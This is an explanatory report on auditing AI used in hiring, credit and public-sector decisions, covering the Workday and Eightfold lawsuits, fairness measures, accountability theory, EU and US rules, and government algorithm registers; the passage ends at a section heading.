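# Publishing audit methods, data and benchmarks for AI used in decisions

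## AI in decisions, audits and accountability

Employers, welfare offices, banks, courts and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, rank and screen people. A hiring tool sorts job applicants, a credit model estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a judge setting bail may see a computed risk score. These are examples of decision-shaping AI, meaning systems whose score, ranking, flag or recommendation affects a decision about a person, whether or not a human signs off on it.

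An audit of an AI system used in decisions is an independent assessment of the system against stated expectations, meant to let others hold someone to account. Every audit leaves behind a written method, the records from which the auditor computed the figures, and the figures themselves. Some also leave a reusable set of test items. People disagree about how much of this the public should see. Supporters of publication expect it to make the organisations behind these systems more accountable. Opponents answer that it exposes the people in the records, spoils the tests and gives away trade secrets.

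### The parties to a decision

Derek Mobley lost an IT job around 2017 and started applying for others. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he sent more than 100 applications to companies that use hiring software from Workday, and all were rejected. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which led him to suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability.

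In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. A plaintiff at that stage needs substantial allegations but not proof, so the order is not a finding that Workday's software discriminates. The order also does not record what score, if any, the software gave Mobley.

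Workday is the vendor, the organisation that builds the system and sells or licenses it. The companies that rejected Mobley are deployers, which use the system to make decisions. Mobley is the affected person. The regulator is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It backed Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported, but its position has since changed. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, said in October 2026 that a 2025 presidential order had ruled out the legal theory Mobley relies on, at least for the EEOC's own actions. Private plaintiffs can still use it.

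The court's order does not include an independent auditor. Workday tests its products, and its spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that it does so rigorously, to confirm that its tools do not harm protected groups. But when a company reports that its product passed its own tests, someone outside the company still has to check that claim.

### From score to decision

Of Workday's tools, the court described Candidate Skills Match in most detail. The tool uses AI to extract the required skills from a job posting and the applicant's skills from the application or résumé. It then estimates how well the two lists match and gives the employer one of six results: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". An organisation can then turn the result into a decision in several ways.

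An employer using a threshold sets a cut-off in advance, for example by sending only applicants rated "good" or better to a recruiter. Software can apply such a rule without human supervision. Mobley and Workday disagree about whether Workday's software does this. Mobley's complaint quotes the company's website on "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", while Workday argued in court that its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer.

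A ranking can exclude applicants without a cut-off. A recruiter who has 400 applications and time to read 40 starts at the top and stops after the 40th, so the 41st applicant is passed over although no rule excluded them. A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, concerns a system of this kind. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the law firm Outten & Golden and the advocacy group Towards Justice brought for two applicants in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers typically look only at the highly ranked applicants and often discard the others before any human has seen their applications. Eightfold disputes the suit, and Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the system relies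 only on information from candidates and employers. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

In the loosest arrangement, the AI only makes a recommendation. A recruiter opens every file and sees the AI's label beside it. The label's influence on the decision can range from none to total, and it may differ between two recruiters in the same office.

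Workday argued that it recommends nobody, so no applicant could have been denied a recommendation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, saying that an applicant whom the AI rated "low" could count as having been refused one, provided the rating reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. But if the employer alone picks the criteria and the software merely applies them, the court said, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer sorts by age. The court left to the parties the question of whether any rating below "strong" counts as a refusal.

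Outsiders can see almost nothing of the human's part in an AI-assisted hiring decision. An applicant has only an email to go on, and it is the same whether a recruiter read the file for ten minutes or never opened it. Workday's customers can switch the AI features on or off, or leave them on and ignore them. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French-language report of November 2026, Workday now says that most of its customers never used the skills-matching feature. The evidence that could settle what happened in a given case is split between Workday and the employer. Workday hosts the applicants' data and can see which customers have enabled AI features, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. The employer can find out what its recruiters did.

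That opacity has legal effects. Workday has asked the court to dissolve the group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It argues that they cannot show that the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Judge Lin has set a hearing for March on whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions in other suits, which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether it used AI.

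### What counts as an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed beforehand. Independence is the most important part of this definition, but companies often speak of "internal audits" when their own staff examine a product. Verma and colleagues say that such work helps developers improve a system and check it against regulations, but outsiders do not regard it as credible, and companies rarely tell them the results. It is clearer to call this an internal evaluation and keep "audit" for an assessment by someone who does not answer to the vendor or the deployer for the verdict.

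An impact assessment is a forecast that an organisation writes, usually before a system it plans to use goes live. It sets out whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation intends to do about it. An auditor examines what the system actually does or did, which even a careful impact assessment can predict wrongly.

A certification is a formal statement that a system meets a standard. The nearest equivalent in this field is the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including hiring tools. As Verma and colleagues describe it, the provider must register the system in an EU database, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE label before putting it on the market. In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the technical documentation and the development process.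 In other cases the provider assesses its own system. A buyer who sees only the label therefore cannot tell whether the system was independently audited or self-assessed.

Auditors also work in very different ways. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces algorithm audits back to an older technique for detecting discrimination. Two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and the researcher compares how landlords treat them over many such visits. The same design works on software. An auditor submits pairs of résumés that differ in one respect and compares the scores, which requires no cooperation from the vendor. At the other end of the range, auditors read the code or compute outcomes from the deployer's records, so someone has to give them access.

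Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for a system's capacity to be examined in this way, and they distinguish it from transparency. Auditability depends on logs, documentation and traceable data. A vendor can keep excellent records and show them only to an auditor, which makes the system auditable even though the public knows nothing about it. A company can also publish a description of its system without having the logs needed to reconstruct last year's decisions.

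### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor first provides information, the two sides then debate it, and the forum then passes judgement, with any consequences that follow. For Bovens, consequences must be possible even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

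Mobley's lawsuit fits the definition well, and it did not require anyone to publish an audit. Workday is the actor and the court is the forum. Workday had to answer the plaintiffs' written questions, and the court took its description of the six match labels from those answers. Lawyers on both sides argue over what the answers mean. The judge rules on the arguments, and if the plaintiffs win she can award damages or order Workday to stop.

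Suppose a vendor commissions an audit and posts the results on its website. Anyone may read them, but nobody has to. A reader who questions the figures has no right to an answer, and bad results need not have any consequences. Bovens made the same point about transparency in general, which can give a forum the information it needs but does not ensure that any particular forum will examine the actor's conduct.

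Bovens counted the ruin of a public image among the informal consequences an actor can face, so bad press can count as one if a journalist can be a forum. He also noted that one body often exposes a failure and another punishes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices can criticise an agency but usually cannot compel it to act, so they leave it to a parliament to put pressure on the minister. A published audit might work similarly, with a researcher finding a disparity, a newspaper reporting it and a regulator opening an investigation. Any of these steps can fail, and the process achieves little unless it reaches someone with power over the vendor or the deployer.

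Kun applies the definition to AI and adds a stage, updating the system, arguing that the aim is better conduct in future. He also observes that writing about accountable AI concentrates on the request for information and the response, and often omits the debate between forum and actor. Arguments about publishing audits similarly tend to be more about what to disclose than about who would then be entitled to ask questions.

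### The basic measures

Most audits of AI used in decisions are based on a few ratios. In the invented example below, a tool screens 300 applicants from two groups for interviews, and we assume the auditor knows which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Advanced to interview | 100 | 35 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified but rejected | 15 | 12 |
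| Unqualified applicants | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified but advanced | 15 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 15% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 12% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. If a tool selects 100 of 200 people in group A and 35 of 100 in group B, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, calls for scrutiny when an impact ratio is below 0.8, as it is here.

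The rule calls only for scrutiny. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice can discriminate through its effects, regardless of intent. To win such a claim under the US age discrimination law, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and show that the practice caused the disparity. A low ratio is relevant only to the first requirement. The ratio is also unstable when groups are small. If group B had only ten applicants, its ratio against group A would be 0.8 if four advanced but 0.6 if three did.

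The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejected. In group B it was 12 of 40, twice group A's rate. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool advanced. Which error gets which name depends on the outcome the analyst labels "positive". In hiring, the positive outcome is an interview, so the false negative is the error that hurts the applicant. In bail or fraud detection, the positive outcome is a flag, so the false positive is the error that hurts the person flagged.

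A good impact ratio can hide bad errors. If the tool ignored group B's files and advanced applicants by coin toss, about 50 of the 100 would get interviews and the impact ratio would be about 1.00, but about half of the group's qualified applicants would be rejected. A tool can also have a low impact ratio when its error rates are the same for both groups. If only 20 of group B's applicants were qualified and the tool made errors at group A's rates, it would advance 17 qualified people and 12 unqualified ones, for a total of 29 and an impact ratio of 0.58. The auditor's choice of which measure to report is therefore substantive, and the numbers alone are not enough to decide which one is fair.

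The available data often determines which measure an auditor can use. Calculating error rates requires knowing how applicants would have done in the job, and an employer never learns this about the people it turned away. An auditor can calculate selection rates just by counting who applied and who was selected. This is one reason published hiring audits, such as those under New York City's hiring law, rely on selection rates and impact ratios.

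### What can be published, and to whom

An audit can produce four things, and people who argue over "publishing the audit" do not always mean the same one.

An audit's results are its figures and the auditor's conclusions. An outsider can use them to compare a system with a norm such as the four-fifths rule, cite a figure in a complaint, or ask the deployer to explain it, but can't tell from the results alone whether the figures are right.

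The audit method is the written procedure: the question, the sample, the measures, the thresholds and the code. Its details can change the result. Suppose the invented tool advanced everyone it labelled "strong" or "good". Of the 100 people advanced in group A, 40 were "strong". Of the 35 in group B, 18 were. An auditor who counts both labels as the favourable outcome reports an impact ratio of 0.70, which is a warning. An auditor who counts only "strong" compares 18% with 20% and reports 0.90, which is a pass. The court in Mobley's case left open the same question of which labels amount to a recommendation. A reader who has the method can see which labels the auditor counted, object to that choice, and apply the procedure to another system.

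The audit dataset is the set of records from which the auditor computed the figures. With the dataset and the method, an outsider can recompute those figures. An outsider can also study questions the auditor did not, such as results for women over 50 when the auditor analyzed sex and age separately, or for single employers when the auditor pooled them. In the lawsuit against Workday, the company argued that the effects of its features would vary from one employer to the next. The judge answered that such variation does not prevent plaintiffs from trying to prove an overall effect with pooled statistics. An auditor also has to decide whether to pool employers before computing any figures, and only someone with the records can check how much that choice affected the results.

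A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant for use on many systems. A hiring benchmark might consist of 500 pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, with a rule that counts how often the two résumés in a pair receive different labels. An outsider with the benchmark and some access to the tools can compare vendors on equal terms, which no audit of a single employer's records allows. However, a benchmark measures the software rather than the decisions employers make with it, so the score is the same whether an employer reads every file or only the top ten. Vendors can also prepare their systems for a fixed test. If the items, or close copies of them, get into a system's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the system was trained on the questions. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose items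 are kept hidden from the vendors being tested.

Each of these four things can be open to different degrees. Anyone can read public material, including rivals and affected people whom nobody thought to invite. Material available on request may eventually reach the same readers, but its owner learns who is asking and can delay or refuse. Vetted access gives approved researchers the restricted data under set conditions, such as working on a secure computer from which they may take only summary figures. These researchers can repeat an audit and contradict it, but an applicant like Mobley cannot get this access. Regulator-only access gives the material to the body with the most power to act, and everyone else has to trust that the regulator examines it. A court can also order access, as the exception for court orders in Workday's contracts illustrates. A single audit can combine these degrees,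 for example by making its results and code public and giving only vetted researchers access to the records.

Publishing an audit's methods, data and benchmarks is different from publishing the model (the software and its learned parameters) or its training data. An auditor who submits paired résumés needs only inputs and outputs, so a vendor can make the whole audit public while keeping its code secret. Publishing the model would not replace an audit, because someone could download and run it and still not know where a particular employer set the cut-off or whether its recruiters ever looked past the first page of results.

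A published audit describes results for groups, so it does not show a person their own file. The applicants who sued Eightfold want the rights that people already have over credit reports, to see the report about themselves and dispute what is wrong in it. A rejected applicant may learn from a published impact ratio of 0.70 that something is wrong with the tool, but not what her own score was or whether it was a mistake.

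### The two arguments

The argument for publication runs as follows.

1. Outsiders who can see an audit's materials can check it, and can find the errors and the convenient choices.
2. What the auditor or the vendor publishes is detailed enough to show harm where there is harm.
3. Someone with power over the vendor or the deployer acts on what comes to light.
4. Affected people can use the material, to contest a decision or to decide where to apply.

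Therefore publication strengthens accountability.

Checking and detail both belong to Bovens's information stage, and both are necessary. If the published figures are too coarse to show a disparity, or if nobody can tell whether they are right, later readers have no usable evidence. Action by the powerful and use by the affected can each lead to the remaining stages, so one may be enough. For example, applicants can sue a vendor when no regulator acts. If both fail, no one is held accountable even though the information is public.

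The argument against publication starts from the costs.

1. Publication exposes the people whose records are in the data.
2. Tests lose their value once the people who build or use the tested systems know them.
3. People who are scored adapt to what they learn about the scoring, and the owners of the systems lose trade secrets.

Therefore publication does harm, and may leave accountability weaker than before.

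These premises apply to different kinds of material. The risk of exposing individuals comes mostly from publishing the dataset, since a table of selection rates identifies hardly anyone unless a group has only one or two people. Publishing a benchmark can spoil it as a test. Applicants can adapt only if they learn what raises a score, which they cannot learn from an impact ratio but might learn from a method that describes the tool's inputs. Some adaptation is welcome, such as acquiring a skill the employer wants, but copying the wording of the job posting into a résumé does not make an applicant more qualified. Trade secrets are mostly in the model. Kun holds that accountability in general is compatible with the other aims of responsible AI, but accepts that disclosure for the sake of accountability can conflict with privacy, intellectual property and safety.

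The premises also support the conclusion in different ways. A spoiled test weakens accountability directly, because the forum then judges the vendor on a figure that no longer describes the system. A breach of privacy wrongs the people in the data, but it weakens accountability only if deployers then stop handing over records or people refuse to let auditors use theirs. Exposing trade secrets weakens accountability only if vendors respond by refusing audits, which they can't do when the law requires them to submit to one.

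## Who oversees AI used in decisions

Few laws require an independent audit of AI systems that help make decisions, though New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, does. Most overseers have to rely on a power to demand documents, and the law that grants this power usually limits what they may publish. These limits vary, so one overseer may be barred from telling applicants a damaging fact about a hiring tool that another could disclose.

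### The overseers and their powers

The powers in this table are the usual ones in Europe and North America. National law adds to them or takes them away.

| Overseer | What it may demand to see | What it publishes | What it can do about a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own decision records, and whatever the contract or the law makes the vendor hand over | Often only a notice that it uses AI; some public bodies owe a register entry | Change the settings, stop using the tool, reverse a decision |
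| Sector regulator (employment, banking, insurance, medical devices) | Records of the firms in its sector | Rules, guidance and settlements; it usually keeps case files confidential | Order changes, fine or sue, depending on its statute |
| Data protection authority | Any information it needs about the handling of personal data | Decisions and annual reports | Ban the processing, order changes, fine |
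| Equality body | Varies widely; some can compel evidence in a formal inquiry | Inquiry reports and guidance | Support a complainant, recommend, sometimes sue |
| AI regulator (under the EU AI Act) | Technical documentation and datasets; source code as a last resort | Little of what it collects | Order corrections, take a system off the market, fine |
| Public audit office | Records of the public bodies it audits | Usually the whole report, with the agency's reply | Recommend, and check later whether the agency complied |
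| Court | Relevant evidence from both sides, including trade secrets | Judgments and most filings; it can seal evidence | Award damages, order a party to stop |
| Academics, journalists, campaign groups | Only what anyone can see, test or request under public records law | Whatever they choose, within privacy and defamation law | Complain to a regulator, publicise, help someone sue |

The deployer can act fastest, since an employer that distrusts a tool can switch it off the same day without proving that anyone broke the law. But the employer is checking its own purchase, and it gets most of its facts about the software from the vendor. New York State's Labor Department matches job seekers with openings using Eightfold, a platform whose scores are the subject of a lawsuit by two job applicants. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that when a state senator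 asked the director of the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) what his agency was doing about the risk, he answered that the agencies using such tools were responsible for it. The Labor Department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment, but did not say whether the lawsuit had led it to take further precautions. ITS has since dropped a provision under which the department would have carried out such assessments jointly with ITS.

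Bank and insurance supervisors can inspect a firm without a complaint, whereas an employment regulator such as the EEOC usually investigates in response to one. How closely a regulator examines firms also depends on which government is in power, as the EEOC's change of position on Mobley's legal theory shows.

Data protection authorities in the EU have strong powers, but they mainly oversee how companies handle personal data. A hiring tool can meet their requirements and still select older applicants far less often than younger ones. Equality bodies deal with that kind of disparity, but in many countries they can do little more than advise, support complainants or publish inquiries.

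A court can get more access to a vendor's files than any other overseer, but only if somebody sues. The parties often have to keep the evidence they exchange confidential, so the public sees mainly what the judge and the lawyers put into open filings. For example, Workday's six match labels are on the public record because Judge Lin described them in her order.

Outsiders without legal powers cannot demand information, but they can choose their own questions, which partly makes up for this. Zou compared New York State's official list of its AI systems with contract records and with what agencies had said elsewhere, and found that the list left out several systems.

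### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU AI Act is the broadest law on AI used in decisions, but most of its requirements for these systems do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that it treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and several uses by police and courts. AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU law, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk.

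The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026 a vendor can therefore still sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law already apply to the tool.

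Besides introducing delays, the Omnibus makes three other changes, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It prohibits more uses of AI, gives the AI Office (a unit of the European Commission) a larger part in enforcement, and extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The last change matters to auditors because they can't compute an impact ratio by ethnicity without knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts processing such data.

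Once the duties apply, the provider (usually the vendor) will have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The Act's opening articles, reproduced with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, including US vendors that sell to European employers. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

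Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce these rules. Some of them already oversee the same organisations under other laws. For example, financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against banks, and data protection authorities will typically enforce it for police and migration systems. An authority can demand the full technical documentation and the datasets used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient. Most breaches of the high-risk duties carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

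The public will see much less than the authority. Providers' entries in the EU database must describe each Annex III system's purpose, the information it uses and, briefly, how it works. They must also include the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions may be the most useful part, because the Act requires them to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. But those figures will come from the provider, and the technical documentation that would let somebody check them goes only to authorities, who must keep it confidential.

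The database will also have gaps. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers need not, so an applicant could look up a hiring tool without learning whether the company that rejected her uses it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. The paper also draws attention to the Act's definition of AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, so some consequential scoring systems might never enter the database.

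### State rules in the United States

In the United States, most rules written specifically for automated decisions come from states and cities. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

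The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers a tool if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. It would probably cover an employer that reads only the top of a ranked list of applicants, even though a recruiter makes every choice.

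The act mainly requires companies to give information to each other and to the person affected. The vendor must tell each deployer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its output. The vendor may withhold information to protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer that it has done so. The deployer must notify people that it uses the tool and explain the tool's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. Both must keep compliance records for at least three years. The act does not require anyone to measure selection rates, commission an audit or publish a test result.

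The attorney general alone enforces these duties. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company first gets a notice and 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This notice requirement expires in 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many actions the office has brought and how many companies got time to fix a problem, which will give outsiders some idea of whether the office is enforcing the law. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an additional full-time post. With so little staff, the office will depend heavily on complaints and on problems that others find.

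The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but it leaves existing discrimination law in place. In discrimination cases, it requires courts to divide fault between vendor and deployer according to what each did, and it voids any contract in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Because a vendor can no longer leave its customers to pay for a discriminatory product, it has a reason to test the product before anyone sues.

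The act also leaves several fields to their existing regulators. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate rules on algorithms and consumer data count as compliant in their insurance business. Medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration are exempt. Most health-care organisations covered by federal health privacy law are also exempt, except when they make decisions about jobs.

California instead regulates these systems through rules that two state bodies wrote under existing laws. The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on it. Those requirements apply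 only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. They do not cover an employer whose recruiters understand the output, review it and can overrule it, although Colorado's act still could. California also requires covered businesses to assess the risks of such systems. They must give the agency the assessment if it asks, but they do not have to publish it.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take reports of misconduct. The registry could help a deployer or a court find out who carried out an audit and whether anyone had complained about that auditor before, but it would not by itself let a reader check the auditor's figures.

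Laws on the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models cover how the models are built rather than the decisions that employers or agencies make with them. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to define and disclose critical harms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI's September 2026 promise to admit outside evaluators also covers only the building of models.

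### Algorithm registers

Governments also deploy AI, and many now keep an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems they use, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey that counted 34 registers in the EU.

In 2021 the United Kingdom introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, and in 2024 it made the form mandatory for central government departments. The records describe what a tool does, why the department uses it and how staff work with it. The requirement is government policy and is not set out in statute. Peljto and colleagues cite a comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, who found that no country had set legally enforceable and comprehensive disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

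Under a 2019 directive, Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must assess their systems as well as describe them. They must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. To compare a department's predictions with what happened later, a citizen needs another source for the outcome.

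In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied a separate Canadian publication, the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. They counted what the fixed fields contained in all 409 entries and coded the statements about data, uncertainty, training and human judgement in the written descriptions. One author did the initial coding and all four settled disagreements, but they didn't measure agreement between independent coders, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations. The study examined only the register entries, so it doesn't show how well any of the systems works.

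Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register. The rest may use no AI or may not have reported it, and the register does not show which. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in development. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of the entries do not specify their data practices.

Das and colleagues classify 86% of the systems as internal, meaning that government staff use them to work more efficiently. These systems can still affect the public by influencing whom officials stop or refuse. The Canada Border Services Agency's SSAName3, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Another tool picks out details for the officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers.

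The entries give the least information on the points that an affected person would want to dispute. Some describe a system as a pilot, which at least warns the reader that it may fail. Others present tasks such as checking identity documents as dependable, without discussing poor images or new kinds of fraud. Many do not mention errors or limitations. The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a score or when they should overrule it. Das and colleagues list the register's main fields, which include users, data sources, expected results and vendors, but not error rates or audits. A journalist or a member of parliament can learn from an entry that a tool exists and which department to question, but will have to get the figures from that department.

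Germany has no federal AI register like those of Canada and the Netherlands. Peljto and colleagues examined the two main platforms that partly fill the gap. Federal bodies describe their AI systems on the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), and the Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry. To assess the platforms, they turned a 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a national register into a checklist and marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible for an outsider to assess. They published the checklists so that others can apply them elsewhere or dispute individual items.

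Participation in MaKI is voluntary. It started in January 2025 with 46 working systems and by May 2026 listed 115, plus 205 that were planned or being phased out. Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's name and purpose. PLS had no information on risk, and MaKI gave a risk classification without the reasoning behind it. MaKI has fields for the data protection impact assessments that EU law requires for risky processing of personal data, but they were empty, with no explanation, for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed. An empty field could mean that the agency did no assessment, that the law required none or that the agency chose not to publish it, and the difference matters to somebody deciding whether to complain.

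Peljto and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist's equal weighting is a weakness, since a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. A total score would therefore mean little, but the list of individual gaps is useful.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that these omissions are common. Amsterdam and Helsinki left welfare fraud detection and predictive policing out of their early registers, according to work by Cath and Jansen that Peljto and colleagues review. The same review cites Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Netherlands, which found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them. But she also found that filling in an entry made officials think about a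 system's legal basis and risks. That is a reason to keep registers even when few people read them, but it doesn't show that registers let the public hold agencies to account.

### How well New York's agencies know their own systems

A register can list only the systems that someone has reported. Auditors in New York have examined this problem more than once. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City had governed its AI from January 2019 to November 2022. The audit covered four agencies, responsible for child welfare, policing, schools and buildings (City & State, 2023). By then the city had abolished its post of algorithms management and policy officer in a reorganisation under a new mayor.

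DiNapoli's office published its follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, or procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. The city had defined AI, written preliminary guidance on generative AI and started developing a risk assessment process.

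The recurring concern was self-reporting. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the technology office relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, and that some risk assessments are voluntary. DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Both can be true, because a growing list may still omit the most important systems. An agency that does not recognise its own scoring tool as AI will not report it, and an auditor who works from the agency's list will not test it.

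The state government has the same difficulty. A 2025 audit by DiNapoli's office made seven recommendations on AI in state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles disputed some of the findings but agreed to proceed with the changes, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The auditors predicted that the state's planned inventory would not capture every use, and Zou's reporting shows they were right. When ITS published the inventory in December 2025, 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported 19 tools between them. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Two agencies have contracts for the same threat-monitoring software, but only one reported it.

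ITS did not check the entries, and its rules let agencies ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons. The ITS director guessed that the list was short because agencies had left tools out for these reasons. An AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that another explanation was the guidance, which is ambiguous about which tools "directly" affect the public. An official who uses software to choose which cases to investigate might reasonably decide that it does or that it doesn't. New York is not the only example, since California reported no high-risk use of AI by any of its agencies last year, despite public controversy over several programmes.

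Audit offices can learn more than such lists disclose because they can inspect an agency's files. They publish what they find, but an agency can still reject their advice. The New York City Comptroller, who is separate from DiNapoli, examined MyCity, a city website with an AI chatbot that answers questions from the public. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The city had spent over $100 million on the wider programme, and the first recommendation was to review whether to continue, change or end it. The New York City Comptroller's (2025) summary records the agency's response as "disagreed".

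In 2025, New York's City Council passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. The office is to analyse the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, evaluate their risks and create a process for complaints from the public. City Hall told City & State in summer 2026 that the budget included six posts for the office, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work when State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's follow-up came out.

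## What open methods and data let other auditors do

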